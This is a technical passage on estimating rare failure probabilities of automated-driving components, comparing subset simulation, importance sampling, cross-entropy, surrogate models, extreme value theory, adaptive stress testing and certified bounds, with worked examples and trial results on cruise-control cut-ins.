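| 0.267 | 3.73 | 2.33 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.9 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.189 | 3.81 | 3.11 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.111 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0 (failure) | 4 | 5 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

About half of the tests kept at the first threshold have strong glare, but only about 1% of those kept at the second do. With 1,000 tests per round, that leaves one strong-glare test on average at the second threshold, and many runs have none. In those runs, the remaining rounds cover only fog, and the estimate ends up near 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

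*Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) reports 50 runs on this function with 500 tests per round. Only nine reached the main failure region. The other 41 gave an average estimate of 2.13 × 10⁻⁷, about 150 times too low.

Kanjilal and Bect made 10,000 runs on the same function. With 1,000 tests per round, the average estimate was 3.21 × 10⁻⁵, very close to the reference value of 3.19 × 10⁻⁵. But most runs gave estimates that were far too low, and a minority gave estimates high enough to offset them. A tester therefore can't use the average over thousands of runs to judge how far to trust a single run.

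Another of Breitung's problems has four equally likely failure regions. Out of 50 runs, subset simulation found all four regions in nine, three in 29, two in 11 and only one in the remaining run. Breitung expected the missed regions to make the estimates too low, but this did not happen in Kanjilal and Bect's runs on a version of the same problem. All four regions shrink at the same rate as the threshold falls, so the conditional probabilities are the same whether a run explores two regions or four. Missed regions matter more to an engineer who wants to know what causes the failures, because they will be absent from the list of failing conditions.

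Breitung also gives an example in which one condition follows a bell curve up to 3.5 standard deviations and has a much heavier tail beyond that. The samples move in the direction that would be right for a bell curve and miss the more probable failures in the tail. Rare weather could easily have this kind of distribution.

Finally, he argues that rewriting a score can change the estimate even if the same tests fail. In his example, one component fails when u₁ exceeds 5 and another when u₂ falls below −4. With linear scores for both, the estimate is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is correct. With an S-shaped score for the second component, he reports 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. His printed formula would not produce this error. Its S-curve never rises above 0.5, so it determines how nearly all the tests are ranked and leads the simulation to the right region. A curve a hundred times taller would produce the error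 he describes.

### Replies from users of the method

Users of subset simulation have mostly accepted the counterexamples and changed the algorithm. Siu-Kui Au, who introduced the method with Beck, co-wrote one such reply, *Robustness of Subset Simulation to Functional Forms of Limit State Functions*, with Yang, Cao and colleagues.

Kanjilal and Bect divide the space of conditions into bins by direction from the average conditions and give each bin its own threshold, so foggy tests are compared only with other foggy tests. On Breitung's function, with 1,000 tests per round, this reduced the typical error from a factor of 36 to about 2 and required 13% more tests. But the bins have to separate the failure regions. When the researchers drew the dividing line so that the main region shared a bin with half of the minor one, the typical error was a factor of 38. Drawing the line in the right place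 requires knowing roughly where the failures are. Without that knowledge, the default is one bin for each combination of high and low values, which means 32 bins for five conditions and about a million for twenty.

Kinnear and DiazDelaO have the algorithm divide the space itself. It finds tests that are closer to failure than all their neighbours, assigns every other point to the nearest of these tests, and runs subset simulation separately around each one. In the run they show, this reaches the main region of Breitung's function. They give no error figures over repeated runs, and they are still working on a version that is efficient with many variables.

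Rashki and colleagues use a different kind of intermediate event, keeping tests that would fail if every condition's distance from its average were multiplied by a factor. The factor starts at two and shrinks to one. On a problem based on another of Breitung's counterexamples, with a failure probability of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, ordinary subset simulation gave 2.58 × 10⁻⁷ after 5,500 tests, while their version gave 1.55 × 10⁻⁵ after 7,321. Their version needs only a pass or fail from each test, which is useful when a detector's confidence is uninformative. However, it assumes that exaggerating the conditions makes failure more likely. Rashki and colleagues note that this may not hold for an "island", a failure region with safe conditions on its far side as well.

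Breitung prefers geometric methods, which search for the most probable failure point and approximate the boundary around it. He would use subset simulation only if a different kind of method can confirm the result. Rashki and colleagues tried a geometric search on the same problem. It found the main region in Breitung's original version, but after they changed one constant in the formula from 1 to 2, it led to the wrong region, both from the average conditions and from ten random starting points. Methods that replace the score with an approximation that is faster to compute can have similar trouble. *Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* (2021) tests one of these methods on the piecewise function above, and most runs underestimated the failure probability at first.

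### A failure without warning

In Breitung's function, the score falls slightly as the glare increases. With a neural network, the score may not fall at all before a failure. Suppose the obstacle detector has two kinds of failure. In fog, its confidence drops gradually until it misses an obstacle, and these failures have a total probability of 10⁻⁶. In clear air, at one particular sun angle on a wet road, a reflection hides the obstacle completely. This failure has probability 10⁻⁴, and the detector is fully confident again if the sun angle changes by one degree in either direction. The true failure probability is 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, nearly all of it from the wet road.

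Only the first round of subset simulation draws tests from the whole operational profile. With 1,000 tests, the probability that all of them miss the wet-road failure is

(1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

The algorithm then keeps the foggiest tests and runs about 4,500 more in fog. A chain can reach the other region only by jumping in one step from fog to a wet road with exactly the right sun angle, because the algorithm rejects the clear conditions in between. Unless that happens, the estimate is about 10⁻⁶, a hundred times too low.

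Each run misses the wet-road failure with a probability of about 0.90, so the probability that ten independent runs all miss it is about 0.37, calculated from the unrounded value. If they all miss it, their estimates agree except for the usual scatter in the fog estimate. The variance formula also gives an ordinary value, because it measures only the variation among tests that the run has made. A guarantee like *SCARCE*'s doesn't help either, because it limits how far an estimate can be too high, and a missed failure makes the estimate too low.

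Random testing is the better way to find failures like the wet-road ones. The ten runs use about 55,000 tests, but only 10,000 of these are random draws from the profile. If the tester had drawn all 55,000 at random, the tests would have included five or six wet-road failures on average, and the chance of finding none would have been 0.4%.

A run that does hit the wet-road failure in its first round gives an estimate ten times too high. The failing test ranks first, so the algorithm keeps it. Nearly every step from it leads to clear conditions with a good score, so the chain repeats the same test, and the second round contains about ten copies. The third contains about a hundred, enough for the run to stop with an estimate of 0.1² × 0.1 = 10⁻³. About one run in ten does this, so the average over many runs is correct, as in Kanjilal and Bect's experiment. A tester who sees nine estimates near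 10⁻⁶ and one of 10⁻³ may discard the last as an outlier, although it comes from the only run that found the main failure.

### A procedure for checking a run

The tester should make at least ten independent runs, each with its own random first round, and compare the logarithms of the estimates. If the coefficient of variation is about 30%, nearly all the estimates should lie within a factor of two of the median. A much wider spread, or two separate clusters, suggests that some runs found a failure region that others missed. With Breitung's function and 500 tests per round, 18% of runs found the main failure region, so ten runs have an 86% chance of including at least one that finds it. To combine the runs, the tester should average the estimates themselves, because a few high estimates would barely change the median.

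A larger first round of about 30,000 random tests has a 95% chance of hitting a region with probability 10⁻⁴, and later rounds can stay at 1,000 tests. An outright failure in the first round is a warning sign if the run otherwise points to a tiny failure probability p. If p were 10⁻⁶, 30,000 random tests would have only a 3% chance of containing a failure. If the first round has no failures, it still shows with 95% confidence that p is below 10⁻⁴, wherever the failures are. This bound doesn't depend on the score, but it is a hundred times weaker than the estimate of 10⁻⁶. The tester should report both.

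A larger first round also helps when the score gives some indication that a failure is near. On Breitung's function, Kanjilal and Bect found that increasing every round from 250 tests to 4,000 reduced the typical error from a factor of about 140 to a factor of 5. An estimate that keeps rising sharply as the rounds get larger is therefore suspect.

An average acceptance rate between 30% and 50% can hide chains that are stuck, so the tester should check each chain separately. In the wet-road example, the foggy chains might accept 40% of their moves while the chain at the wet-road failure accepts almost none. A chain that repeats one test throughout has usually reached a very small region or a sharp edge, and the tester should run extra tests around it. A sudden drop in every chain's acceptance rate from one round to the next suggests that the steps have become too long or that the score has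 become flat.

**Surviving ancestors.** Every test in a later round descends from one of the 100 tests kept after the first round, and the software can record which one. If the tests in each chain were independent, about 40 of the 100 would still have descendants among the tests kept at the fourth threshold. Tests in a real chain resemble each other, so the number will be lower, but if only two or three remain, the estimate depends on a few lucky draws. The tester should also check what the lost ancestors had in common. If half of them had strong glare and no surviving ancestor does, the run has stopped searching in the direction of strong glare, rather than just losing individual tests. In the wet-road example, this check shows nothing wrong unless the first round hit the failure.

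The tester can also check the estimate by repeating the run with a different score. The second score must have the same zero as the first but rank the tests differently. Cubing the first score would not help, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. For the detector, the tester could replace the confidence with its margin over the confidence of the next candidate box, or score clear-weather tests as closer to failure than they seem. In a dissertation on a modified version of subset simulation, Blandfort similarly proposes verifying a result by altering the geometry of the score. If the two estimates differ by more than the scatter, at least one run has gone wrong. When a run has missed a failure region, the higher estimate is often the better one, but subset simulation can also overestimate. In one driving trial, it did so by a factor of three to four.

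The tester can check for missed failures by planting some. This means picking a small patch of conditions whose probability is known from the operational profile and having the software record a failure whenever a test falls inside it. If the patch has probability 10⁻⁴ and the estimate does not rise by about that much, the search cannot find failures of that kind. A patch with a sharp edge would have exposed the problem in the wet-road example, since nine runs in ten would have missed it too. The tester should also plant failures where the score changes gradually as conditions approach the patch, and put them in several parts of the ODD. A search that finds them all may still miss a smaller patch or one with a different shape.

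A tester can check a subset simulation run against crude Monte Carlo at an easier threshold, because the run also estimates the probability of reaching every score above zero. The threshold has to be one that random tests reach often enough to count. At a probability of 0.001, 100,000 random tests give about 100 hits and a relative error of about 10%. If the two estimates differ by much more than that, the run was already wrong at this threshold.

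A run can agree at the easier threshold and still have missed a failure region. On Breitung's function, a run that has lost the glare region gives an estimate only about 7% too low at a probability of 0.001, well within the error, but its final estimate will be about a hundred times too low. The tester should therefore also compare where the hits are, because about seven of the 100 would have extreme glare and the run would have no tests there. Breitung also mentions a suggestion to look for a sharp bend in the curve of probabilities, but he doubts that the curve would reveal the problem in most of his other examples.

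The 100,000 random tests would also contain about ten wet-road failures, which makes this comparison the strongest of the seven checks. It also requires the most testing, roughly twice as much as the ten runs themselves. If the tester does the random tests first, they can also serve as the larger first round.

### Newer methods for several failure regions

Recent methods try to sample several failure regions at once. They use importance sampling, which draws tests from a distribution that favours failures and weights each test to correct for that bias. A single distribution tends to concentrate on one region, so these methods use a mixture of several distributions, called components.

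*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) combines this with the falling thresholds of subset simulation. Its method, subset adaptive importance sampling, picks the tests closest to failure from each component separately, so that one component cannot supply all of them. Each component then moves towards the promising tests nearest to it.

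The safe cross-entropy method in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) starts with 20 components and removes the redundant ones. It draws its early tests from a heavy-tailed distribution, which spreads them further from average conditions.

*Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (Helal and Elvira, 2026) uses a normalizing flow, a neural network that reshapes simple distributions into complicated ones. The training rewards components for differing from the mixture as a whole, which keeps them from collapsing onto the same region. A broad distribution supplies 30% to 50% of the tests at the start of training and 5% to 15% at the end.

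| Method | Test problem | Components | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset adaptive importance sampling | Four regions, p = 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 | 34% |
| Subset adaptive importance sampling | Same | 4 | 4.5% |
| Subset adaptive importance sampling | Same | 6 | 3.5% |
| Older cross-entropy method | Three regions, rarest version | 3 | 24% |
| Safe cross-entropy method | Same | Chosen automatically | 8% |
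| Repulsive flow mixture | Four regions, p = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 | 38% to 51% |
| Repulsive flow mixture | Same | 4 | 1.4% to 3.3% |

The cross-entropy figures are errors in the average of 50 runs, while the others are typical errors of a single run. The first three rows use 200 tests per component in each iteration. The ranges for the flow mixture cover runs of 37,000 to 702,000 tests.

The number of mixture components matters far more than the number of tests. With two components, the flow mixture's error was still 38% after 702,000 tests, about the same as crude Monte Carlo would have, while with four it was 3.3% after 37,000. In the four-region problem from 2025, two components converged to the two most probable failure points and missed two regions that contain about 40% of the failure probability. Helal and Elvira note that the number of components is straightforward to choose when the number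 of regions is known, but a tester looking for unknown failures does not know how many regions there are. Starting with 20 components and removing the surplus is more practical, provided that there are fewer than 20 regions and the early tests reach them all.

Gao and Karniadakis also measured a case in which separate runs gave similar but wrong estimates. In the rarest version of the three-region problem, the older method's estimates had a coefficient of variation of only 7%, but their average was 24% off because the runs tended to miss the third region. The safe version of the method had a coefficient of variation of 15%, and its average was 8% off. That error is still too large to be chance, since the average of 50 runs should be accurate to about 2%.

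These results all come from two-variable formulas with a score that changes smoothly over most of the space, and none of the formulas includes a small patch where a component fails without warning. The heavy-tailed and broad distributions make a method more likely to find such a patch early on, but when many conditions vary, the patch fills a tiny part of the space they have to cover. Both methods also phase these distributions out. The safe cross-entropy method has almost stopped using its heavy-tailed distribution by the final iteration, and the flow mixture calculates its estimate from the learned components alone. If a method has not found the wet-road failure by then, its final tests will almost certainly miss it, and the weights of the other failures will look normal.

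## Choosing between subset simulation and other methods

A tester who cannot run ten million random tests has several alternatives to subset simulation. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues separate three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A tester needs a probability to check the obstacle detector against a limit such as 10⁻⁵, but a developer who is about to retrain it may learn more from a list of its failures. A regulator may instead ask for an upper bound, a value that the failure probability p is very unlikely to exceed.

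### Importance sampling

Importance sampling corrects for drawing tests from a failure-prone distribution, the proposal h(x), by weighting each failure:

p ≈ (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ), where w(x) = π(x)/h(x)

If the proposal produces a certain kind of fog 100 times as often as the operational profile does, each miss in that fog counts as a hundredth of a miss. The estimate is correct on average for any proposal that can produce every failure, but how much it varies depends heavily on the proposal. The ideal proposal is the profile restricted to the failure region. Every test then fails and has a weight of p, so one test would be enough, but nobody can use this proposal because calculating the weight requires knowing p.

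A good approximation can still greatly reduce the number of tests needed. In the earlier example with fog and glare, the detector fails at a severity of 4. If the tester centres the proposal there instead of on 0, half the tests fail, and about 450 tests give an error of 10%. For the same error, subset simulation needs about 44,000 tests and crude Monte Carlo needs about 3.2 million.

But the tester has to know where to put the centre. If the score has a gradient with respect to the conditions, the tester can follow it to the most probable failure point. The first-order reliability method stops there and treats the failure boundary as a straight line through that point, which gives p ≈ Φ(−β), where β is the point's distance from average conditions. In the example, β is 4 and the boundary is straight, so the answer is exact. Helal and Elvira warn that such approximations can be inaccurate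 when there are many conditions, a strongly curved boundary or several failure points. For a neural network, the gradient with respect to the pixels is easy to get, but the gradient with respect to fog also requires a differentiable simulator.

### Missed regions and dominant weights

Suppose a detector's performance depends only on brightness u, a standard normal variable. It fails in extreme glare, when u is above 4, and in very dim light, when u is below −3. The dim-light failures have a probability of 1.35 × 10⁻³, so they make up nearly all of the failure probability p. A tester who knows only about the glare failures centres the proposal on 4. Each test then has about one chance in 10¹² of landing in the dim region. After 450 tests, the estimate is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with an apparent error of 10%, but the true value is 44 times as large.

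*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this for two failure regions on opposite sides of the average. As failures become rarer, the true relative error grows exponentially, but the error the tester calculates from the results almost always stays moderate.

If one of the 450 tests landed in the dim region, say at u = −3, its weight would be e²⁰, or about 485 million. That one test would raise the estimated probability to about a million, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

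Milder versions of this are common when many conditions vary. If the proposal for each standard normal variable is 20% too wide and there are five variables, 1,000 weighted tests give about as much information as 780 unweighted ones. With 100 variables, they give about as much as seven, because a handful of tests have most of the weight. The tester can detect this by calculating the effective number of tests, (Σw)²/Σw². This check does not reveal a missed region, because the calculation includes no tests from that region.

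Subset simulation uses no weights, so it works much better than importance sampling with 100 variables. It also starts with random tests from the whole profile. In the brightness example, a first round of 1,000 tests has a 74% chance of including a dim-light failure. However, subset simulation needs a graded score, its tests resemble one another, and it can lose a failure region between rounds, as it often did on Breitung's function. Importance sampling is the better choice for a tester who already knows all the failure regions and has few conditions to vary.

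### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method learns the proposal during the run. The tester chooses a family of distributions h(x; v), such as normal distributions whose centre and spread are the parameters v. The algorithm then looks for the member of the family closest to the ideal proposal, by maximising

Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ) ln h(xᵢ; v)

Early tests rarely produce a failure, so the algorithm begins with an easier threshold, as subset simulation does. In each round it draws tests from the current proposal, keeps those closest to failure, fits a new proposal to them and lowers the threshold. When the threshold reaches zero, the tester calculates the weighted estimate from the final proposal.

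Gao and Karniadakis build on an improved version that does not discard tests. This version replaces the pass-or-fail indicator with Φ(−g(x)/σ), which is close to 1 for a clear failure and close to 0 for a clear pass. As σ shrinks from round to round, this factor approaches the indicator. The algorithm chooses each σ to keep the coefficient of variation of the weights near a preset target.

The cross-entropy method carries a fitted distribution from one round to the next, whereas subset simulation carries the tests themselves. The tests in a cross-entropy round are therefore independent draws, and any number of machines can run them at once. However, the chosen family of distributions may be unable to represent the failure region.

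Arief and colleagues compared the methods on a two-variable problem whose failure region has two most probable points, with failure probabilities as low as about 10⁻²⁴. Cross-entropy with a single normal distribution found only one of the points, and its estimates were about 50% too low, although its calculated error was mostly below 5%. It did well with two normal distributions. Adaptive multilevel splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. Errors of this size are tolerable at 10⁻²⁴, but they were not apparent from either method's output. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) write in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that general-purpose methods such as these give up a full guarantee in exchange for needing no detailed knowledge of the system.

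### Surrogate models for costly tests

If one test takes an hour, even a few thousand tests may be too many. The tester can then train a surrogate, a fast model that predicts the score from the conditions, and run the ten million random tests on the surrogate.

In *Adaptive design of experiments via normalizing flows for failure probability estimation*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) use a neural network as the surrogate. They point out that only the sign of the score affects p, so the surrogate has to be accurate near the failure boundary but can be wrong about the size of the score elsewhere. Their algorithm trains the network on the tests so far, draws new conditions from where the network predicts a score near zero, runs the real component there and retrains. It skips conditions too close to earlier tests. One version allows larger gaps between tests where conditions are rare in the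 operational profile, because errors there have less effect on p. Moss and colleagues use a probabilistic surrogate in a similar loop to test a runway detector.

A surrogate can be accurate overall and still give a poor estimate of p. For a detector with p = 10⁻⁵, a surrogate that always predicts a pass is right in 99.999% of cases but gives an estimate of zero. A network trained on a few hundred tests is especially unlikely to predict a narrow failure such as the wet-road reflection. Helal and Elvira add that a surrogate may need a lot of training data when there are many conditions or the boundary is complicated. Subset simulation can also run on the surrogate when p is too small to estimate even with ten million fast tests.

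### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory, which extrapolates from near misses to collisions, can use recorded driving instead of a simulator. The tester first chooses a threat metric, such as the brake threat number, and a threshold u above which an event counts as a near miss. A generalized Pareto distribution then describes how far near misses go beyond the threshold:

P(metric > x) = ζ (1 + ξ(x − u)/s)^(−1/ξ)

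Here ζ is the probability of exceeding the threshold, s sets the scale and ξ sets the shape of the tail. To estimate the probability of a collision, the tester fits s and ξ to the near misses and sets x to the value at which a collision becomes unavoidable.

The result is sensitive to ξ. Suppose a fleet records 100 events with a brake threat number above 0.5, s is 0.1, and a collision is unavoidable at 1. The formula predicts 1.7 collisions over the same distance if ξ is 0.1, 0.1 collisions if ξ is −0.1, and none if ξ is −0.2, where collisions become impossible. An uncertainty of about 0.1 in ξ is normal with 100 events. A lower threshold provides more events, but the distribution may no longer fit them. Åsljung describes the usual compromise of choosing the lowest threshold that still gives a good fit, often by checking that ξ stays constant as the threshold changes.

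Åsljung tested the approach on 250,000 km of human driving and compared the results with crash statistics. A metric tied to the point where a collision becomes unavoidable gave credible estimates, but the model could be fitted to the data in two ways that led to different conclusions. Fitting it to only the most extreme events made the drivers look much safer than average, which Åsljung attributes to their being trained test drivers. This is plausible, but it also means that the crash statistics could not be used to determine which fit was right.

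Traffic researchers widely use the same method. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) applies it to near misses in simulated traffic, and *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reviews studies that use sensor data from automated vehicles to estimate crash risk on roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. These studies estimate crash rates for traffic as a whole, not failure rates for one component.

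Extrapolating from near misses in recorded driving doesn't require constructing an operational profile, because the recordings already sample real driving conditions. But the method assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of near misses. A car that often brakes late will have near misses that warn of collisions, while a car whose detector works perfectly until a reflection hides a pedestrian may have none to extrapolate from.

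### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing trains a reinforcement-learning agent to make a system fail in a plausible way. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the agent chooses a disturbance at each time step, such as an error in a sensor reading. The simulator applies the disturbance, then returns its likelihood and whether the system failed. The agent earns more reward for failures and for likely disturbances, so over many runs it approaches the most likely path to failure.

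The approach has been useful in aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports several categories of near mid-air collision in simulations of a prototype of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The researchers shared these with its developers, and the results contributed to the system's certification case.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) describes the first trial on a commercial driving system, a truck planner from Torc Robotics. In a simulated motorway scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck. The researchers added noise to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The standard deviation of the noise along the road was 1 metre plus 2% of the distance, or 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres.

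The study compared random noise with adaptive stress testing and with diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS). DiFS trains a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce noise sequences. It keeps the 30% of sequences that brought the vehicles closest together, retrains the model on them and repeats. Adaptive stress testing and DiFS both had 1,000 training runs before the evaluation.

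| How the noise was chosen | Evaluation runs | Running time | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2,000 | 26 hours | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 5.5 hours | 94.6% | $0.023 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.9 hours | 3.1% | $0.518 |

Adaptive stress testing produced far more collisions than DiFS, but they tended to follow a single pattern and needed noise that was much less likely. DiFS found only nine, in more varied circumstances and with noise about as likely as in the random runs. In four of the nine, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could. The researchers count the other five as planner failures.

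They also sorted 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing into three typical noise patterns. Replaying these patterns caused collisions again in every scenario tested, which gives developers something specific to fix.

The trial found failures but did not measure a failure rate. The 94.6% and 3.1% are the shares of runs that ended in collision when the algorithms chose the noise to cause collisions. Converting them into a rate would require the weight π/h for each run, and despite the paper's title, Warner and colleagues report no weighted estimate. The only evidence about the rate comes from the 2,000 random runs, which put it below 0.15% at 95% confidence for this one scenario and the assumed noise.

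The noise model is an assumed upper limit on sensor error, not a measured one. Warner and colleagues argue that a truck whose sensors meet this limit should be at least as safe as the simulated one. That is reasonable for the size of the errors, but a real tracking error can also persist for many time steps, and a persistent error may be more dangerous than larger errors that cancel out.

### Methods that promise a bound

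Deep-PrAE (Arief et al., 2020) produces an upper bound on p by deliberately overestimating the failure region. It assumes orthogonal monotonicity, meaning that making any condition more extreme never turns a failure into a pass. If a detector passes with fog at 2 and glare at 1, it must also pass with less of both. Each passed test therefore clears a rectangle of conditions, and the method treats everything outside the cleared rectangles as a possible failure.

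That region has a jagged outline with thousands of corners. A neural network learns a smoother region that contains it. In a car-following example, this reduced the number of most probable points from 5,644 to 42. Importance sampling with a normal distribution at each of these points then estimates the smoother region's probability. This stage needs no further tests of the component, because the network classifies conditions as inside or outside the region.

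The bound holds only if the monotonicity assumption is true, the search finds all the most probable points, and the distribution of conditions is known and has light tails, as a normal distribution does. The wet-road reflection violates the monotonicity assumption, so a rectangle cleared by a passed test can still contain failures, and the "upper bound" may be too low.

Even a valid bound can be too loose to use. Arief, Cen and colleagues tested Deep-PrAE on a classifier of German traffic signs, with random noise added to every pixel (*Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*). At the lower noise level, crude Monte Carlo gave an error rate of 2.0 × 10⁻⁶, while Deep-PrAE's upper bound was 2.88 × 10⁻⁵, about 14 times higher. If the limit had been 10⁻⁵, the classifier would have failed the check even though its estimated error rate was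 five times lower than the limit. The guarantee was also doubtful, because the researchers spent 72 hours finding 100 of the most probable points, then stopped, although they expected there to be many more.

Their own version, Deep IS, tests the classifier on the weighted samples instead of relying on the learned region. It gave an estimate of 2.04 × 10⁻⁶ and needed about 419,000 tests for a 10% error, but its guarantee is much weaker. Its close agreement with the reference value is partly luck, because that value comes from about 36 errors in 18 million tests and is uncertain by about 17%.

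In April 2026, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, published a bound that makes no assumption about the shape of the failure region. The tester draws a share α of the tests from a distribution aimed at suspected failures and the rest from the ordinary profile. This is a defensive mixture, and it keeps every weight at or below 1/(1 − α), so no single test can dominate. With confidence 1 − β,

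p ≤ Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)) × 1/(1 − α)

where Z is the weighted estimate, V is the sample variance of the weighted results and N is the number of tests. The bound assumes that the tests are independent draws from the mixture and that the tester can calculate both densities. A missed failure region does not invalidate it, because the ordinary draws still cover the whole profile.

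This protection requires many tests when failures are rare, because the last term does not shrink however well the tester chooses the proposal. At 95% confidence, that term alone requires at least 860,000 tests to support a limit of 10⁻⁵, whereas crude Monte Carlo requires 300,000 tests with no misses. The new bound does allow misses, which helps when verifying a detector that is only slightly better than the limit. If p is 5 × 10⁻⁶, an almost perfect proposal with α = 0.1 needs about 1.9 million tests.

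Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on more frequent failures. For a simulated quadrotor with a failure probability of about 1.37%, a million tests gave a bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from the standard method. For a cruise control that failed in 0.845% of cases, the bound also approached the true value faster than the standard method's did.

### Combining cheap and costly simulators

A tester often has a fast, crude simulator as well as a slow, faithful one. Multilevel Monte Carlo, which is unrelated to the levels of subset simulation, estimates p mostly with the fast one and then corrects the result:

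P(slow fails) = P(fast fails) + [P(slow fails) − P(fast fails)]

To estimate the bracket, the tester runs both simulators under the same conditions. Only conditions in which the component passes in one simulator and fails in the other contribute to the estimate. If the simulators are similar, these conditions all lie close to the failure boundary.

In *A Multilevel Interacting Particle System Method for the estimation of Failure Probabilities* (August 2026), Aylwin and Pinto use a series of simulators, each more accurate than the last but needing more computation. Their algorithm moves the tests towards the boundary as the accuracy increases, so it wastes few of the computationally heavy runs on tests that clearly pass. It converges faster than ordinary multilevel Monte Carlo.

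The proof assumes that, under all conditions, the simulators' errors stay within a bound that shrinks at a known rate from each simulator to the next more accurate one, and that scores do not cluster around zero. These assumptions are natural for the equations that Aylwin and Pinto solve in their experiments, where a finer grid gives a more accurate answer. They are harder to defend for driving simulators. If the fast simulator does not model reflections on wet roads, it can disagree completely with the more accurate one under conditions that it scores as an easy pass, and the algorithm will not search those conditions.

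### Matching the method to the job

The costs and numbers of conditions below are rough guides for a failure probability around 10⁻⁵.

| Method | Aim | Cost per test | Number of conditions | Outcome needed | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude Monte Carlo | Number or bound | Milliseconds | Any | Pass or fail | Not needed |
| Subset simulation | Number, with examples of failures | Seconds | Any, including hundreds | Graded | Not needed |
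| Importance sampling around known failure points | Number | Minutes | Up to about 20 | Pass or fail | Help to find the points |
| First-order approximation | Rough number | Minutes to hours | Up to about 20 | Graded and smooth | Needed |
| Cross-entropy method | Number | Seconds | Up to about 20 with normal distributions | Graded | Not needed |
| Surrogate model | Number | Minutes to hours | Up to about 20 | Graded | Not needed |
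| Cheap and costly simulators together | Number | Mixed | Any | Graded | Not needed |
| Extreme value theory | Number with a confidence interval | Recorded driving | Any | Graded, with meaningful values | Not needed |
| Adaptive stress testing | List of failures, often of one kind | About a minute | Many | Pass or fail, plus a distance | Not needed |
| DiFS | Varied list of failures | About a minute | Many | Graded | Not needed |
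| Deep-PrAE | Upper bound, if harsher conditions never help | Seconds | Up to about 20 | Pass or fail | Not needed |
| Defensive mixture with a finite-sample bound | Upper bound | Milliseconds | Up to about 20 | Pass or fail | Not needed |

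## Trials on driving and landing functions

Engineers have tried subset simulation and closely related methods on cruise controls, automatic landing systems and a highway autopilot. These are whole functions rather than single components, and most contain nothing learned from data. Still, some of the trials compare their estimates with a large Monte Carlo reference, which shows how close the estimates come on systems more complicated than a formula.

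### A cruise control with a 30-metre range

Gyllenhammar and colleagues wanted to know how often a car under adaptive cruise control would injure someone when another car cuts in. They took an example cruise control from Matlab, allowed it to brake at up to 10 m/s², made the brakes respond faster and assumed perfect sensing. This version crashed so rarely that a Monte Carlo estimate for comparison would have taken several billion simulations. They therefore limited the sensing range to 30 metres, as might happen after a sensor fault, and the software treats the road beyond that as empty. Braking at 10 m/s² over 30 metres removes at most about 24 m/s (88 km/h) of closing speed, so if the car closes faster than that on a car at steady speed, it will crash however good its controller is.

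The cut-ins came from a statistical model of 12,443 recorded ones. The model describes each cut-in with 15 numbers. Twelve are the coefficients of two fifth-degree polynomials, one fitted to the other car's movement along the road and one to its movement across it. The other three are the duration of the cut-in and the speed and lateral position of the car under test. The model uses a mixture of six bell-shaped distributions for cut-ins from the left and another mixture of six for those from the right.

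The trial used only one of these twelve distributions. That distribution produced about ten times as many collisions as the next worst, so it probably accounts for most of the danger. The results are therefore probabilities per cut-in of this dangerous kind, not per average cut-in or per kilometre.

The score combines the need for braking with the speed of impact:

g = (1 + τ) − (min(BTN, 1) + Δv)

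Here BTN is the brake threat number, Δv is the speed difference at impact in metres per second (zero if the cars do not collide), and τ is 26.2. A near miss that needs 60% of the available braking scores 27.2 − 0.6 = 26.6, while a collision at 10 m/s scores 27.2 − 11 = 16.2. The score can add a ratio to a speed because subset simulation uses only the order of the scores. Every collision ranks below every near miss, and faster collisions rank below slower ones.

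A score of zero here means a collision at 26.2 m/s (94 km/h) or more, but this speed is only the threshold at which the run stops. To estimate injuries, the researchers used two S-shaped curves from an earlier statistical study of crashes to find the injury probabilities for every simulated crash. One curve gives the probability that the worst injury is at least serious, and the other gives the probability that it is at least critical. At 26.2 m/s, the probability of a critical injury is 40%.

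The total includes crashes from every level. From each level except the last, the method removes the tests that seeded the next one and averages the injury probability q over the rest. It then adds up the averages:

P(injury) = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w_m q_m

The weight w of a level is the probability of reaching that level but not the next. In this trial, 5% of the first level's tests went on to the second level, and 10% of each later level's tests went on to the next, so the weights should be 0.95, 0.045, 0.0045 and so on. No tests go on from the last level, so its weight is the probability of reaching it. One run gives both injury probabilities because each crash has a value on both curves.

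The researchers made 36 independent runs and compared them with 193 million random simulations.

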